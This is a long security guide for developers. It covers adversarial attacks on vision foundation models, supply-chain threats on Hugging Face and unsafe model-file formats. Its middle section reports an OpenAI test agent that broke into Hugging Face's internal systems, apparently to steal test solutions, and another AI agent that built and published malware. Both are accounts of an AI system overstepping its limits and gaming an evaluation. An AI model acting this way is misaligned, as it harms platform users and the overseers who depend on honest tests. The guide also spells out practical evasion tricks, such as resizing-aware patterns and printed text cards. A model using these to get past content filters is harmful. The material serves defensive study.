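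Training for longer did not always help the defender. In one test, a model after five passes through its data was right on 95.38% of ordinary pictures and 55.02% of pictures with the pattern. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on ordinary pictures but fallen to 28.96% on those with the pattern, a drop that a developer testing only ordinary pictures would have missed.

Attacking SAM requires a different kind of universal pattern because the model's output also depends on where the user clicks. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) addresses this for SAM2, the version that also handles video. While computing the pattern, the attack divides each frame into regions and assigns a random click or box to each, so that the pattern doesn't depend on any particular click or box. It also disrupts the similarity between successive frames, which SAM2 uses to follow an object.

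### One altered picture for many tasks

An attacker who computes each picture separately can do much more damage. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked vision transformers, the type of network behind DINOv2 and many versions of CLIP. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and, in each layer, computes how much each square's description should draw on every other square. Researchers call these proportions attention.

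The attack multiplies each entry of the original picture's attention, A, by the corresponding entry of the altered picture's attention, A′, and makes the sum of the products as small as possible. Where A is large, the product is small only if A′ is close to zero, so the network stops attending to the squares that mattered most. The attack also moves the feature vector away from its original value. Because it uses no labels or knowledge of the task, the same altered picture can disturb every system built on that backbone.

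| Task | Backbone | Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Three vision transformers | 2 | 97.4% to 98.4% success |
| Classification by typed class names | CLIP | 8 | Accuracy fell to 0% |
| Finding the caption that belongs to a picture | CLIP | 2 | Right caption no longer first for 99.8% of pictures |
| Writing a caption | CLIP inside BLIP-2 | 8 | Score for agreement with human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.07 |
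| Segmentation | DINOv2 | 8 | Overlap with the correct areas fell from 0.420 to 0.008 |
| Estimating depth | DINOv2 | 8 | Error rose from 0.49 to 1.46 |

The second row matters most to a beginner who uses CLIP with typed class names. Such a system has no trained head, so the attacker lacks only the list of names, and Silva and colleagues' attack succeeded without that list.

These results require the attacker to use the same backbone as the target system. When Silva and colleagues made images to fool one version of CLIP and gave them to another version with a different architecture, the correct caption lost first place in only 6.4% of cases. For two other models that match images with text, the figures were 2.4% and 5.5%. The researchers consider attacks carried over to a different model a limited threat in practice.

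### Models derived from CLIP

Many specialised models are made by modifying CLIP's weights. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models share CLIP's weaknesses, using DenseCLIP, which detects objects, and ZegCLIP, which segments pictures. They measured an attack's success as the share of the model's accuracy it destroyed, so a fall from 24 to 12 counts as 50%. The attack could change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255.

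An attack computed on CLIP removed 99.8% of CLIP's accuracy at finding captions but only 15.8% of DenseCLIP's accuracy at detecting objects. An attack computed on DenseCLIP removed all of DenseCLIP's accuracy but only 9.0% of CLIP's. Liu and colleagues then combined the two attacks, using 6 of the 8 steps against DenseCLIP and 2 against CLIP. The combined attack removed 78.8% of DenseCLIP's accuracy and 99.5% of CLIP's. For ZegCLIP, it removed 74.9% of the segmentation accuracy and 91.7% of CLIP's accuracy.

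The paper's headline figure of 89.15% for DenseCLIP is the average of 78.8% and 99.5%, and it applies to an attacker who has the weights of both models. The seller on the marketplace has only the public model's weights, so the relevant figure is 15.8%.

This low figure seems to conflict with Ban and Dong's results on fine-tuned models, probably because the two attacks targeted different parts of the network. Ban and Dong disturbed the first layer, which fine-tuning barely changes. The attack on plain CLIP targeted the final comparison between picture and text, which an object detector doesn't make when it runs. The measures of success also differ, so the size of the gap means little. But a developer should not treat 15.8% as the most an attacker could achieve against a model derived from CLIP.

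### Attacks from written instructions

Until recently, an attacker had to write or adapt a program for each new aim. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to accept the aim as an ordinary sentence, such as a request to make a segmentation model fail. The language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network turns the numbers into a pattern that can be added to any picture. Training used eight NVIDIA H200 processors, which few marketplace sellers own. Once trained, the program makes patterns for new instructions without further optimisation, so whoever trains it first does most of the computing.

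Sun and colleagues computed their patterns on several versions of CLIP and SAM and ran some of their tests on other versions. On four unseen versions of CLIP, with a budget of 12 steps, the untargeted pattern succeeded on 76.5% of pictures, averaged over seven collections. X-Transfer, an earlier universal attack, had the same average, so the language model made the attack easier to direct but not stronger. Both attacks succeeded much less often against models that write captions, at about 20%.

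For SAM, the limit was 10 steps. When SAM2 was prompted with a click, its overlap with the correct outline fell from 55.2% to 23.4% on one collection of everyday photos. With a box, it fell only from 73.9% to 55.7%, perhaps because a box gives the model more information about where the object ends. In the same comparison, the pattern from *Vanish into Thin Air* lowered the overlap to 44.1% with a click and 71.2% with a box.

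One pattern could also disturb both families. X-Transfer, which attacks CLIP, barely affected SAM2. When Sun and colleagues used their program to make a pattern against several kinds of model at once, the pattern clearly reduced SAM2's performance and still fooled CLIP on 50.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 64.7% for their specialised CLIP pattern.

### Detectors of synthetic images

The closest recent parallel to the marketplace's filter is software that classifies photos as real or AI-generated. Like the filter, it often consists of a frozen backbone and a small two-class head, and some people benefit from its mistakes. *Backbone is All You Need* compares three such detectors, built on CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin (another vision transformer).

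The attacker in this study knows the backbone but not the head, so they first train a stand-in head on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. They then alter each picture in 14 small steps, moving its features away from the correct class and towards the wrong one, while changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The researchers tested the attack on 9,000 images from nine generators and 1,000 real photos, counting only pictures that the detector had judged correctly before the attack.

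| Backbone used to compute the attack | Success against the CLIP detector | Success against the Swin detector | Success against the DINOv2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | about 56% | 8% to 10% |
| Swin | about 56% | 99% | 8% to 10% |
| DINOv2 | 31% | 28% | 56% |

An attacker who knew the backbone did almost as well as one with the complete detector, whose success rates were 100% for CLIP and Swin and 62% for DINOv2. Training the stand-in head on just 100 real and 100 generated pictures still gave a 98.5% success rate against the CLIP detector. Success fell to 85% when the attacker trained on a different collection of pictures, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know which random edits the developer had made to the training pictures. A seller would similarly have plenty of pictures of allowed and banned goods but not the developer's own 5,000.

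In the same study, Arakelyan and colleagues' simpler attack succeeded in only 50%, 51% and 28% of attempts against the three detectors. This fits the expectation that it would be weak against systems with two classes.

### Why one backbone is harder to fool than another

The last column of that table shows an advantage for DINOv2, but it shrinks when the attacker knows which backbone the site uses. About 90% of attempts fail if the attacker prepared for another backbone, compared with 44% if the attacker prepared for DINOv2. Even the 8% to 10% success rate understates the damage, because many scores moved towards the wrong answer without crossing the threshold between real and fake. The researchers also measured the chance that each detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. For the DINOv2 detector, this fell from 0.83 to between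 0.60 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

The limit of 62% with full knowledge is also suspicious, because an attacker with all the weights should usually do better. The 14 steps used may have been too few. Silva and colleagues used 250 steps with the same budget and almost completely destroyed DINOv2's segmentation. Segmentation is a different test because it depends on fine detail, but their result shows that DINOv2's features are not hard to disturb in general.

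To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that DINOv2's features may be more stable because it learned to describe both whole pictures and their parts, while Swin may rely more on texture. They did not test this conjecture, and it doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer better from DINOv2 than to it. Perhaps an attack that succeeds on DINOv2 has to change features that CLIP and Swin also use, while an attack on CLIP can exploit details that DINOv2 ignores.

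The training method alone can make a large difference to how exposed a system is. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* compares ten backbones with the same architecture, a small ResNet, trained on the same pictures by different methods. The attack is a form of feature matching in which a trained network makes the changes to the images. When the attacker prepared with the small everyday pictures the backbones were trained on, success on a downstream task with ten kinds of animals ranged from 21.2% to 98.3% across the ten backbones.

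When the attacker prepared with pictures from the animal collection, the attack succeeded at least 86.5% of the time against every backbone. Its success rate against the backbone that had been most resistant rose from 21.2% to 91.2%. Much of that backbone's apparent resistance had come from the attacker's use of unsuitable pictures. A seller can collect suitable ones from the marketplace's listings.

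### Pictures outside the laboratory

A success rate is an average over many pictures, and a seller usually cares about one. If an attack succeeds 9% of the time, the seller can't tell in advance whether this particular knife photo will be among the 9%. Several attempts improve the odds. If the outcomes were independent, at least one of ten different photos would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

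Photos of the same knife probably tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. The site would also receive ten uploads of the same knife, so a low success rate gives a small marketplace some protection if it counts repeated uploads, but very little otherwise.

Another objection is that laboratory images reach the model exactly as the attacker made them, whereas a website usually shrinks and compresses each upload first. If a website reduces a photo from 1,568 to 224 pixels across, each pixel of the small copy is roughly the average of 7 × 7 = 49 original pixels. If the attack shifted the brightness of each original pixel by 8 steps up or down at random, the shifts would mostly cancel, leaving about 8 / √49, or 1.1 steps. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it discards fine detail.

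A seller who knows or guesses the final image size can compute the pattern for the small copy and then enlarge it. All 49 pixels in a block would then shift together, so their average would keep the full 8 steps. Resizing is therefore a serious obstacle mainly to careless attackers.

Compression also affects honest users. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of ordinary editing, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, on six models from OpenAI and Meta in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. The edits changed the feature vectors and could lower the accuracy of systems built on them, so a site that compresses pictures heavily to spoil attacks may reject more legitimate listings. Changing brightness or contrast spoils an attack less than compression does because it leaves the attack's fine detail in place. Sun and colleagues found that their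 pattern still often fooled CLIP under the strongest brightness and contrast changes they tried, though contrast changes made it moderately less effective.

Sun and colleagues also tested commercial services, whose weights are not public. They computed patterns on public versions of CLIP and asked each service to describe the altered pictures. When the attack was limited to 16 steps, GPT-4o's description counted as a match for the attacker's target in 67.7% of cases, GPT-5-mini's in 58.6% and Gemini 3 Flash's in 60.6%. Judging by these percentages, the test probably used only about 100 pictures per service, and the descriptions often resembled the target only loosely. The average similarity score for GPT-4o was 0.28, compared with 0.47 for a method that computes each picture separately. Newer models have since appeared, but the marketplace would not escape these attacks merely by replacing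 its own filter with a commercial one.

The success rate depended heavily on the choice of attack. In the same tests, an older method that also used CLIP succeeded in no more than 4% of cases. A service that resists one published attack may therefore fail against another.

A camera is harder to attack than an upload form, because the attacker controls the object in front of it and not the pixels. A faint pattern would have to survive printing, changing light and different viewing angles. Attackers can avoid this difficulty by using something large and visible. Silva and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which text stickers on pictures made CLIP classify them by the words and ignore the rest of the image. A seller could photograph a knife next to a printed card with the word "teapot". Large letters survive compression and resizing, and making the card takes no knowledge of machine learning.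 However, anyone who looked at the listing would notice the card. A backbone that was never trained on text should be much less vulnerable to this trick.

The results above are a poor guide to how exposed YOLO systems are. The closest case is DenseCLIP, but its 15.8% figure is for an attack transferred from CLIP, and YOLO's weights don't come from CLIP. An owner who runs a published YOLO model unchanged should expect white-box attacks. If the images come from the owner's camera, the attacker must still find a pattern that works when printed.

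### A way to rate exposure

An owner can roughly rate how likely an attack is by answering three questions. Laboratory success rates don't measure this likelihood. The first question is who controls the picture. The rating is low if only staff supply pictures, medium if outsiders can place things in front of the owner's camera, and high if outsiders can upload files. The second is how much the person who controls the picture would gain from a wrong answer from the model, also rated low, medium or high. An attacker needs both an opportunity and a reason, so the exposure is the lower of these two ratings.

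The backbone can then lower the result by one level, but only if attacks computed on popular models rarely work on it and outsiders can't find out which backbone the system uses. The reduction should never be larger, because DINOv2's advantage in the detector study depended on the attacker preparing for the wrong model. The levels are a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured how often small systems suffer such attacks.

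| System | Control of the picture | Value of an error to that person | Backbone | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace filter for weapons | High: seller uploads a file | High: a forbidden sale | Frozen CLIP | High |
| The same filter | High | High | Frozen DINOv2, kept secret | Medium |
| Camera that opens an office door | Medium: visitor faces the camera | High: entry to the building | Public face model | Medium |
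| Skin cancer app | High: patient supplies the photo | Low: patient is harmed by an error | Public, retrained | Low |
| Sorting a shop's own product photos | Low: staff only | Low | Any | Low |

The skin cancer app has a low rating because a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has no reason to alter the photo, even though Huang and Chen fooled such an app with 94% of their pictures. The rating would rise if an insurer began paying claims based on the app's answers. The rating covers only deliberate attacks, so an app with a low rating can still be dangerously inaccurate.

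For the marketplace, the value of an error depends on what is being sold. A seller who hides a counterfeit handbag might gain $50 and lose the account if caught, which could justify a medium rating. A weapons seller has more to gain, and the site would bear more responsibility for the sale. If one filter screens for both, the developer should base the rating on weapons. The exposure is then high if the filter is built on CLIP or FashionCLIP. Switching to DINOv2 would lower it to medium until a seller discovers the change or starts preparing pictures for both backbones, which takes only one extra upload per item.

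## Choosing a model and checking where it came from

Suppose the marketplace's developer chooses DINOv2 and searches for it on Hugging Face. The results include Meta's original and versions that other people have converted to another file format, compressed to run on a phone or fine-tuned for a particular kind of photo. Many of these versions also have "dinov2" in their names. A careless choice can bring in hidden code or a backdoor that Meta's file does not have, and the developer cannot count on finding either later.

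### How a flaw spreads through a hub

A hub keeps each model in a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of every change. Anyone can download the files, alter them and publish the result in a new repository. If the original publisher later corrects or deletes a file, the copies do not change. Often the only link between a copy and the original is a line in the copy's description naming the original, which the copy's publisher can leave out.

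A copied model may inherit the original's flaws, depending on the flaw and how the copy was made. Conversion changes the file format but keeps the weights, so it can remove hidden code but not a backdoor. Compression rounds the weights to fewer digits, which usually changes the model's answers only slightly. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but often too little to stop an attack prepared on the original.

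Nguyen and colleagues traced a small text model, which judges whether writing is positive or negative, through several such steps. An image model would spread in the same way. The original had about 655,000 downloads when the researchers looked. A security scanner had flagged it because one of its files could run code on the computer that opens it.

Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from this one. Only four used a safer file format, and nobody had scanned most of the 24. Developers had also written the model's name into the code of 449 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software. One of these projects, the automation tool activepieces, uses the model in a plug-in and publishes its software as ready-to-run packages, so every package includes the reference to the model. Eighty-two web applications hosted on Hugging Face also used the model.

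If the publisher replaced the flagged file, a program that downloads a new copy of the model by name would get the replacement. A server with a saved copy would still have the old file, and the 24 derivatives would keep what they had inherited from it. People who installed a package containing the model would probably never see the warning, because it is on a web page they have no reason to visit.

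### How many flagged models are in use

Nguyen and colleagues took the 16,977 flagged models in their study from a database run by the security company Protect AI, as it stood in January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and web applications.

| Where they looked | Flagged models they found there | How far these had spread |
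|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Some of these uses are harmless. The model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. But the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and derivatives whose publishers did not name the original. Only 43 of the 419 derivatives were flagged, but not all of them had been scanned.

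In this study, "vulnerable" covers only code that runs when a program opens the file, harmful operations that run when the model is used, and backdoors built into the model's architecture. It does not cover adversarial examples or backdoors that come from manipulated training pictures. The part of the study that examined code closely included 289 flagged models. Of these, 237 had code that runs when the file is opened, 59 had harmful operations and none had an architectural backdoor, so the study is mostly evidence about dangerous files.

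The study does not report image models separately. The best indication of their number is that Ultralytics, the software library behind many YOLO detectors, accounted for 44 of the 817 projects examined closely. Ultralytics' own YOLO11 had 100 derivatives, the most of any flagged model. It comes from its original publisher, and a flag from an automatic scanner does not prove that anyone planted anything in it, but a beginner should find out what the warning is about before using the file.

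### Why laboratory results may not fit a public model

A user who has found a genuine model may want to know how well it resists attack. Published attack success rates can mislead, because researchers often test attacks on models they trained themselves. Zhang and colleagues collected public image classifiers, 245 from papers on machine-learning security and 665 from elsewhere, mainly libraries that publish models trained for high accuracy. The security papers' models were generally less accurate. For example, well-known attack papers reported an average accuracy of 69.0% on one set of pictures with a hundred classes, compared with 78.5% for the public models in the collection.

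The difference affected model stealing, in which an attacker sends pictures to a private model and trains a copy on its answers. More accurate models were harder to copy among the 665 general models but easier to copy among the weaker security models. The attack failed on a very large public model with 145 million parameters. Another attack, membership inference, tries to work out whether a particular picture was in the training data. Some of the less accurate security models appeared to resist it better than public models did.

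Zhang and colleagues also ran a backdoor detector called Neural Cleanse on public models that they assumed were clean. It raised a false alarm on 20.9% of the models trained on one common picture set and 13.7% of those trained on another. Two other detectors raised no false alarms on the same models.

Since the public models were safer in some respects and more exposed in others, a user cannot correct a laboratory figure by adding or subtracting a few points. The main experiments also left out adversarial examples, so they give no direct evidence about the seller's knife photo. A published test of the exact model the developer plans to use is more useful than a strong result on a similar one.

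### False publishers and altered copies

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text. Soon afterwards, an account named Open-OSS published its own "privacy-filter", copying OpenAI's description almost word for word. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the page told visitors to run a script, which installed a program for stealing passwords and other data on Windows computers. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours.

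HiddenLayer, the security company that exposed the fake, thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Download counts are therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to treat the whole computer as compromised, avoid logging in to anything from it until they had wiped it, and change every password and access key stored there.

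Look-alikes are also becoming easier to make. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake version of a Llama language model that an AI agent built and published through a new account on 24 November. Five hours later the same account, now under another name, published a second fake, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the company that found them knew of no real victims.

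Programs usually request a model by account and model name, such as "facebook/dinov2-base". If an owner gives up an account and the hub lets someone else register its name, old programs may start downloading the new owner's files, even if the user typed everything correctly. Hive Security lists this kind of takeover, called namespace hijacking, among five ways to attack model repositories. It is unclear how often this happens.

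Attackers can also take over an account that is still in use. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites the discovery in 2023 of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token lets a program act for the account's owner, and some owners can change hundreds of models. Checking the publisher's name won't reveal the takeover, because the attacker is using the publisher's real account.

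A model with genuine weights can still be unsafe if the files distributed with it have been altered. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who republishes a harmless model after changing its program code and settings, which integrity checks rarely cover. For an image classifier, the settings may include the list that matches each output number to a class name. Swapping "knife" and "teapot" on that list would make the system label knives as teapots without changing any weights.

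A change to a repository can also be very brief. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, used to check a model's settings for unapproved code and then fetch the files in a separate request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that an attacker who changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get code past the check. On a popular repository, someone could make a change, undo it immediately and still affect a few users by chance. Hugging Face fixed this in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026. The developer's classifier doesn't need this library, but any repository can change after a user reads its page and before their program downloads the files.

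### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The attacks described so far leave the hub itself intact, but a hub can also be broken into. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had been running the agent in a test of hacking skill, and Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or web applications. The company also checked its own software packages and reported that they were clean. It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of that account. In it, the company states that the only customer content the agent reached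 was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

The agent gained enough access to endanger software that others depend on. It obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code and opened a request for such a change, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. When noze wrote, no outside investigator had confirmed these findings. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly describes them as limited, since finding no tampered package does not mean the agent lacked the access to make one.

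According to the public record, Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models, but the record does not show that anyone compared every hosted model with a trusted copy. A user who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could check that model by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

### A procedure for choosing a model

None of the following steps requires any knowledge of machine learning.

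1. **Find the original publisher's page.** Start from the publisher's own website or the research paper and follow the link to the hub. Read the account name letter by letter, because the genuine one may be unexpected. Meta publishes DINOv2 under the account "facebook".
2. **Compare the publisher and the dates.** An account that appeared last week is unlikely to be the source of a model from 2023. If the page names a parent model, the file is a derivative, and the developer should look at the parent before deciding.
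3. **Prefer a model with thorough documentation.** It should describe the training pictures, the intended uses and the known weaknesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that nothing prevents publishers from lying in these descriptions, so documentation helps in choosing between honest publishers but cannot show that one is honest.
4. **Pin an exact revision.** Hugging Face gives every saved state of a repository a 40-character identifier. A program that names this identifier gets the same files every time, whereas a program that asks for "main" gets whatever is newest.
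5. **Record the hash of every file**, including the settings.
6. **Keep a local copy** of the files and run the system from it. The system then keeps working if the original disappears or changes.

Pinning also helps with two of the threats above. A stranger who registers an abandoned name cannot, in practice, produce different files with the old identifier, so the download fails instead of bringing in the stranger's model. A change that lasts a fraction of a second has no effect either, because every request is for the same fixed version. However, corrections no longer arrive automatically, so somebody has to look for them.

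Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but its software does not require it, so the developer has to add it. If the developer also records the model's full name, the link that led to it, the revision, the hashes and the download date, the marketplace's owner can check the work. The owner can ask someone to download the pinned revision on another computer and compare the hashes.

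### What a hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters for a file of any size. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing a single weight in a model would change its fingerprint just as completely, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The command to calculate it is `sha256sum` on Linux or `Get-FileHash` on Windows, followed by the file's name.

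Suppose the developer records the hash of a model file in June. In August the developer downloads the file again from the same address and compares the two hashes. The result depends on what has happened in the meantime:

| The file in June | What happened before August | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Yes |
| Contained a backdoor | Nothing | Yes |
| Clean | An attacker replaced it | No |
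| Contained a backdoor | The publisher replaced it with a clean version | No |

A match means that the file is the same as in June, but the June file may still have been bad, as the second row shows. A mismatch means only that the file has changed, and in the last row the change was an improvement. After a mismatch, the developer should keep using the old copy until the publisher explains the change, and should stop using it if the publisher says it was dangerous.

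The developer also needs a trustworthy hash to compare the first download with. If the only published hash is on the same page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A hash on the publisher's own website, or one that somebody else recorded months earlier, is better. Some models have been shared with no hash at all. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) counted 22 such models in an early public collection of image networks.

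### Signed models

A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker who takes over the hub can replace the model and the hash on its page, but cannot forge the signature.

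Hugging Face lets publishers sign changes to their repositories, but few do. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. Signing keys are a nuisance because publishers have to store them safely for years and users have to find out which key belongs to whom. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes most of this work. The publisher's program creates a single-use key, and the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as an email account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to that account. The program signs the model and records the details in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from.

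The log lets users check that they are getting the same version of a model as everyone else, not one prepared specially for them. A thief who steals a publisher's login can use it to sign a model with a valid signature, but the publisher may notice if it watches the log for signatures it did not make.

Version 1.0 of Sigstore's tool for checking model signatures came out in April 2025. Once the tool is installed, a user can check a model with one command, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The user has to supply the identity that should have signed the model, because the owner of a look-alike account can sign a fake under their own name and produce a valid signature. To check DINOv2, for example, the user must already know that Meta publishes it and which identity Meta signs with.

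Industry groups have since promoted the idea. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer worked on a common signature format, according to tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its own paper, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. Evidence that ordinary users benefit is much harder to find. The 2% figure covers the older method, and there seems to be no comparable count for the new one.

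Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that signing is premature because the tools are still changing and other problems may be more urgent. They answer that the hubs could introduce it without waiting for every software library. This debate makes little difference to a small marketplace. If the publisher has signed the model, checking the signature is worth the few minutes it takes. If not, the developer still has the pinned revision, the hash and the local copy. In either case, the check confirms who published the model and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can sign a backdoored model without knowing it.

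### Is an obscure model safer?

Choosing a model that hardly anyone uses may give the developer some protection against adversarial examples, because sellers are less likely to have prepared attacks for it. With the earlier invented figures, an attack on a backbone with 20 users would cost $10,000 and bring in only $400.

That protection disappears when a single target is valuable enough. If a weapons dealer would gain $30,000 from getting past the filter, an attack with a 40% chance of success is worth $12,000, even with no other victims. The dealer still has to identify the backbone, but an obscure model on a public hub is as easy to download as a famous one.

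A model with an unfamiliar name may also be built on a familiar backbone. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, 3,765 of the flagged models named a parent, but there were only 530 parents, or about one for every seven models. An attack prepared on a parent may well work on all the models built on it. The developer would then be exposed to attacks aimed at a popular model, but without that model's maintainers to deal with them.

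Hidden code and backdoors are more likely to go unnoticed in an obscure model, because fewer people are looking for them. A model with no record of failing a security test may never have been tested.

The better choice is a model that researchers have studied closely but that attackers won't all try first. DINOv2, downloaded from Meta's own account, fits this description better than CLIP, and the detector experiments give some support for preferring it. The developer should use a stranger's fine-tuned version of DINOv2 only for a strong reason, such as much higher accuracy on the marketplace's own photos, and should first check whether training a head on Meta's original does as well.

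## Loading a model file without running an attacker's code

The developer now has a pinned copy of Meta's DINOv2 and a record of its hash. The next step is to open the file, which would run any code hidden in it with the developer's permissions.

### Why opening a file can start a program

In memory, a model is a set of connected Python objects, such as layers and settings. Pickle, Python's standard tool for saving such objects, writes a list of instructions for rebuilding them, which Python carries out when it opens the file. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others fetch a Python function by name and call it with inputs from the file. A legitimate file uses these calls to rebuild a layer, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call that too. Pickle is designed to work this way, so no update will fix it, and its documentation warns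 against opening files from untrusted sources.

The alternative is to store only data. A safetensors file holds the model's weights as arrays of numbers, with their names and sizes, and contains no code to run. The user still needs code that defines the model's architecture, which usually comes from a well-known library. ONNX, another format, removes that need by describing the model's arithmetic as a series of steps from a fixed list, such as "multiply" and "add".

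| Format or loading mode | What the file contains | What an attacker can still do | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python pickle, including PyTorch files opened in full | Instructions for rebuilding the whole model | Run any program | Usually nothing, but sometimes code for unusual layers |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | A pickle file, from which the loader accepts only arrays and simple values | Exploit a flaw in the loader, or put code in the architecture files | Code for the architecture |
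| Keras file in safe mode | A text description of the layers, and the weights | Exploit gaps in the checks on the description | Usually nothing, but sometimes code for unusual layers |
| ONNX | The weights and a list of arithmetic steps | Little, unless the user installs extra kinds of step | A program that runs ONNX files |
| safetensors | Arrays of numbers | Little through this file, but can put code in the architecture files | Code for the architecture |

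Any of these files can hold a backdoored model, which the next section covers.

A PyTorch file's name doesn't show whether it is safe to open. Files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin may contain pickle instructions, and loading them in weights-only mode (`weights_only=True`) makes the loader refuse most of those instructions. Pickle is still common among honest publishers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

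A strict loader also rejects some harmless files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights-only mode refused 96 of 254 harmless models (37.8%). Most beginners will probably have less trouble, since a file containing only the weights of a standard ResNet should open normally. YOLO users have more reason to expect failures. Qin and colleagues note that PickleBall, a restricted loader that works out which functions each library's models need, still failed on 36 of 51 harmless YOLO models.

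### Six flaws in loaders presented as secure

Keras and Skops can both save a complete model without pickle. Skops does this for scikit-learn, a library of mostly simpler machine-learning methods. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format that holds only data, and their developers present the result as more secure. Digregorio and colleagues read both programs' source code in 2025 and found six flaws, each of which let a model file run any program while loading. They made a test file for each flaw and uploaded the files to Hugging Face, with its permission, to see what its scanners would report.

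| Loader | The flaw | Fixed by version | Hugging Face's label for the test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The description could name a function from outside Keras as a layer | 3.9 | Unsafe |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch off safe mode | 3.11.3 | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras, older .h5 files | The loader ignored the safe-mode setting without a warning | 3.11.3 | Unsafe |
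| Skops | The security check overlooked part of an entry that the loader used | 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops | A similar mismatch in another kind of entry | 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops | A tool for documenting models could switch to a pickle-based loader without a warning | 0.13.0 | Unsafe |

JSON cannot run code, but the loader turns names in the JSON description into working Python objects, so it has to check every name to be safe. After the first flaw, Keras accepted only functions from a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The second flaw let attackers get around that restriction by misusing functions from those modules. A format that can describe almost any model needs many such checks, while ONNX needs far fewer because it has a fixed list of steps.

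Before this work, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had no entry for the newer Keras format and only one for Skops. Apparently few people had looked for any, so a beginner could have mistaken the low count for a sign of safety.

When the researchers reported the third flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers then fixed it. The same research group has since found another way to bypass safe mode, using a layer that loads a second model in a less secure format. Digregorio and colleagues report that the Keras team already knew about this bypass.

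Safe mode, which is on by default, is still worth leaving on because it blocks the simplest attacks. It works best in a recent version of Keras, but many people don't have one. Even after version 3.9 fixed the first flaw, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones.

### What a "Safe" label means

Digregorio and colleagues compared five model hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. It ran four scanners on the researchers' six files and showed the most severe result as the overall label. The files contained undisguised attacks on flaws that had been public for several weeks, but only three of the files were labeled "Unsafe".

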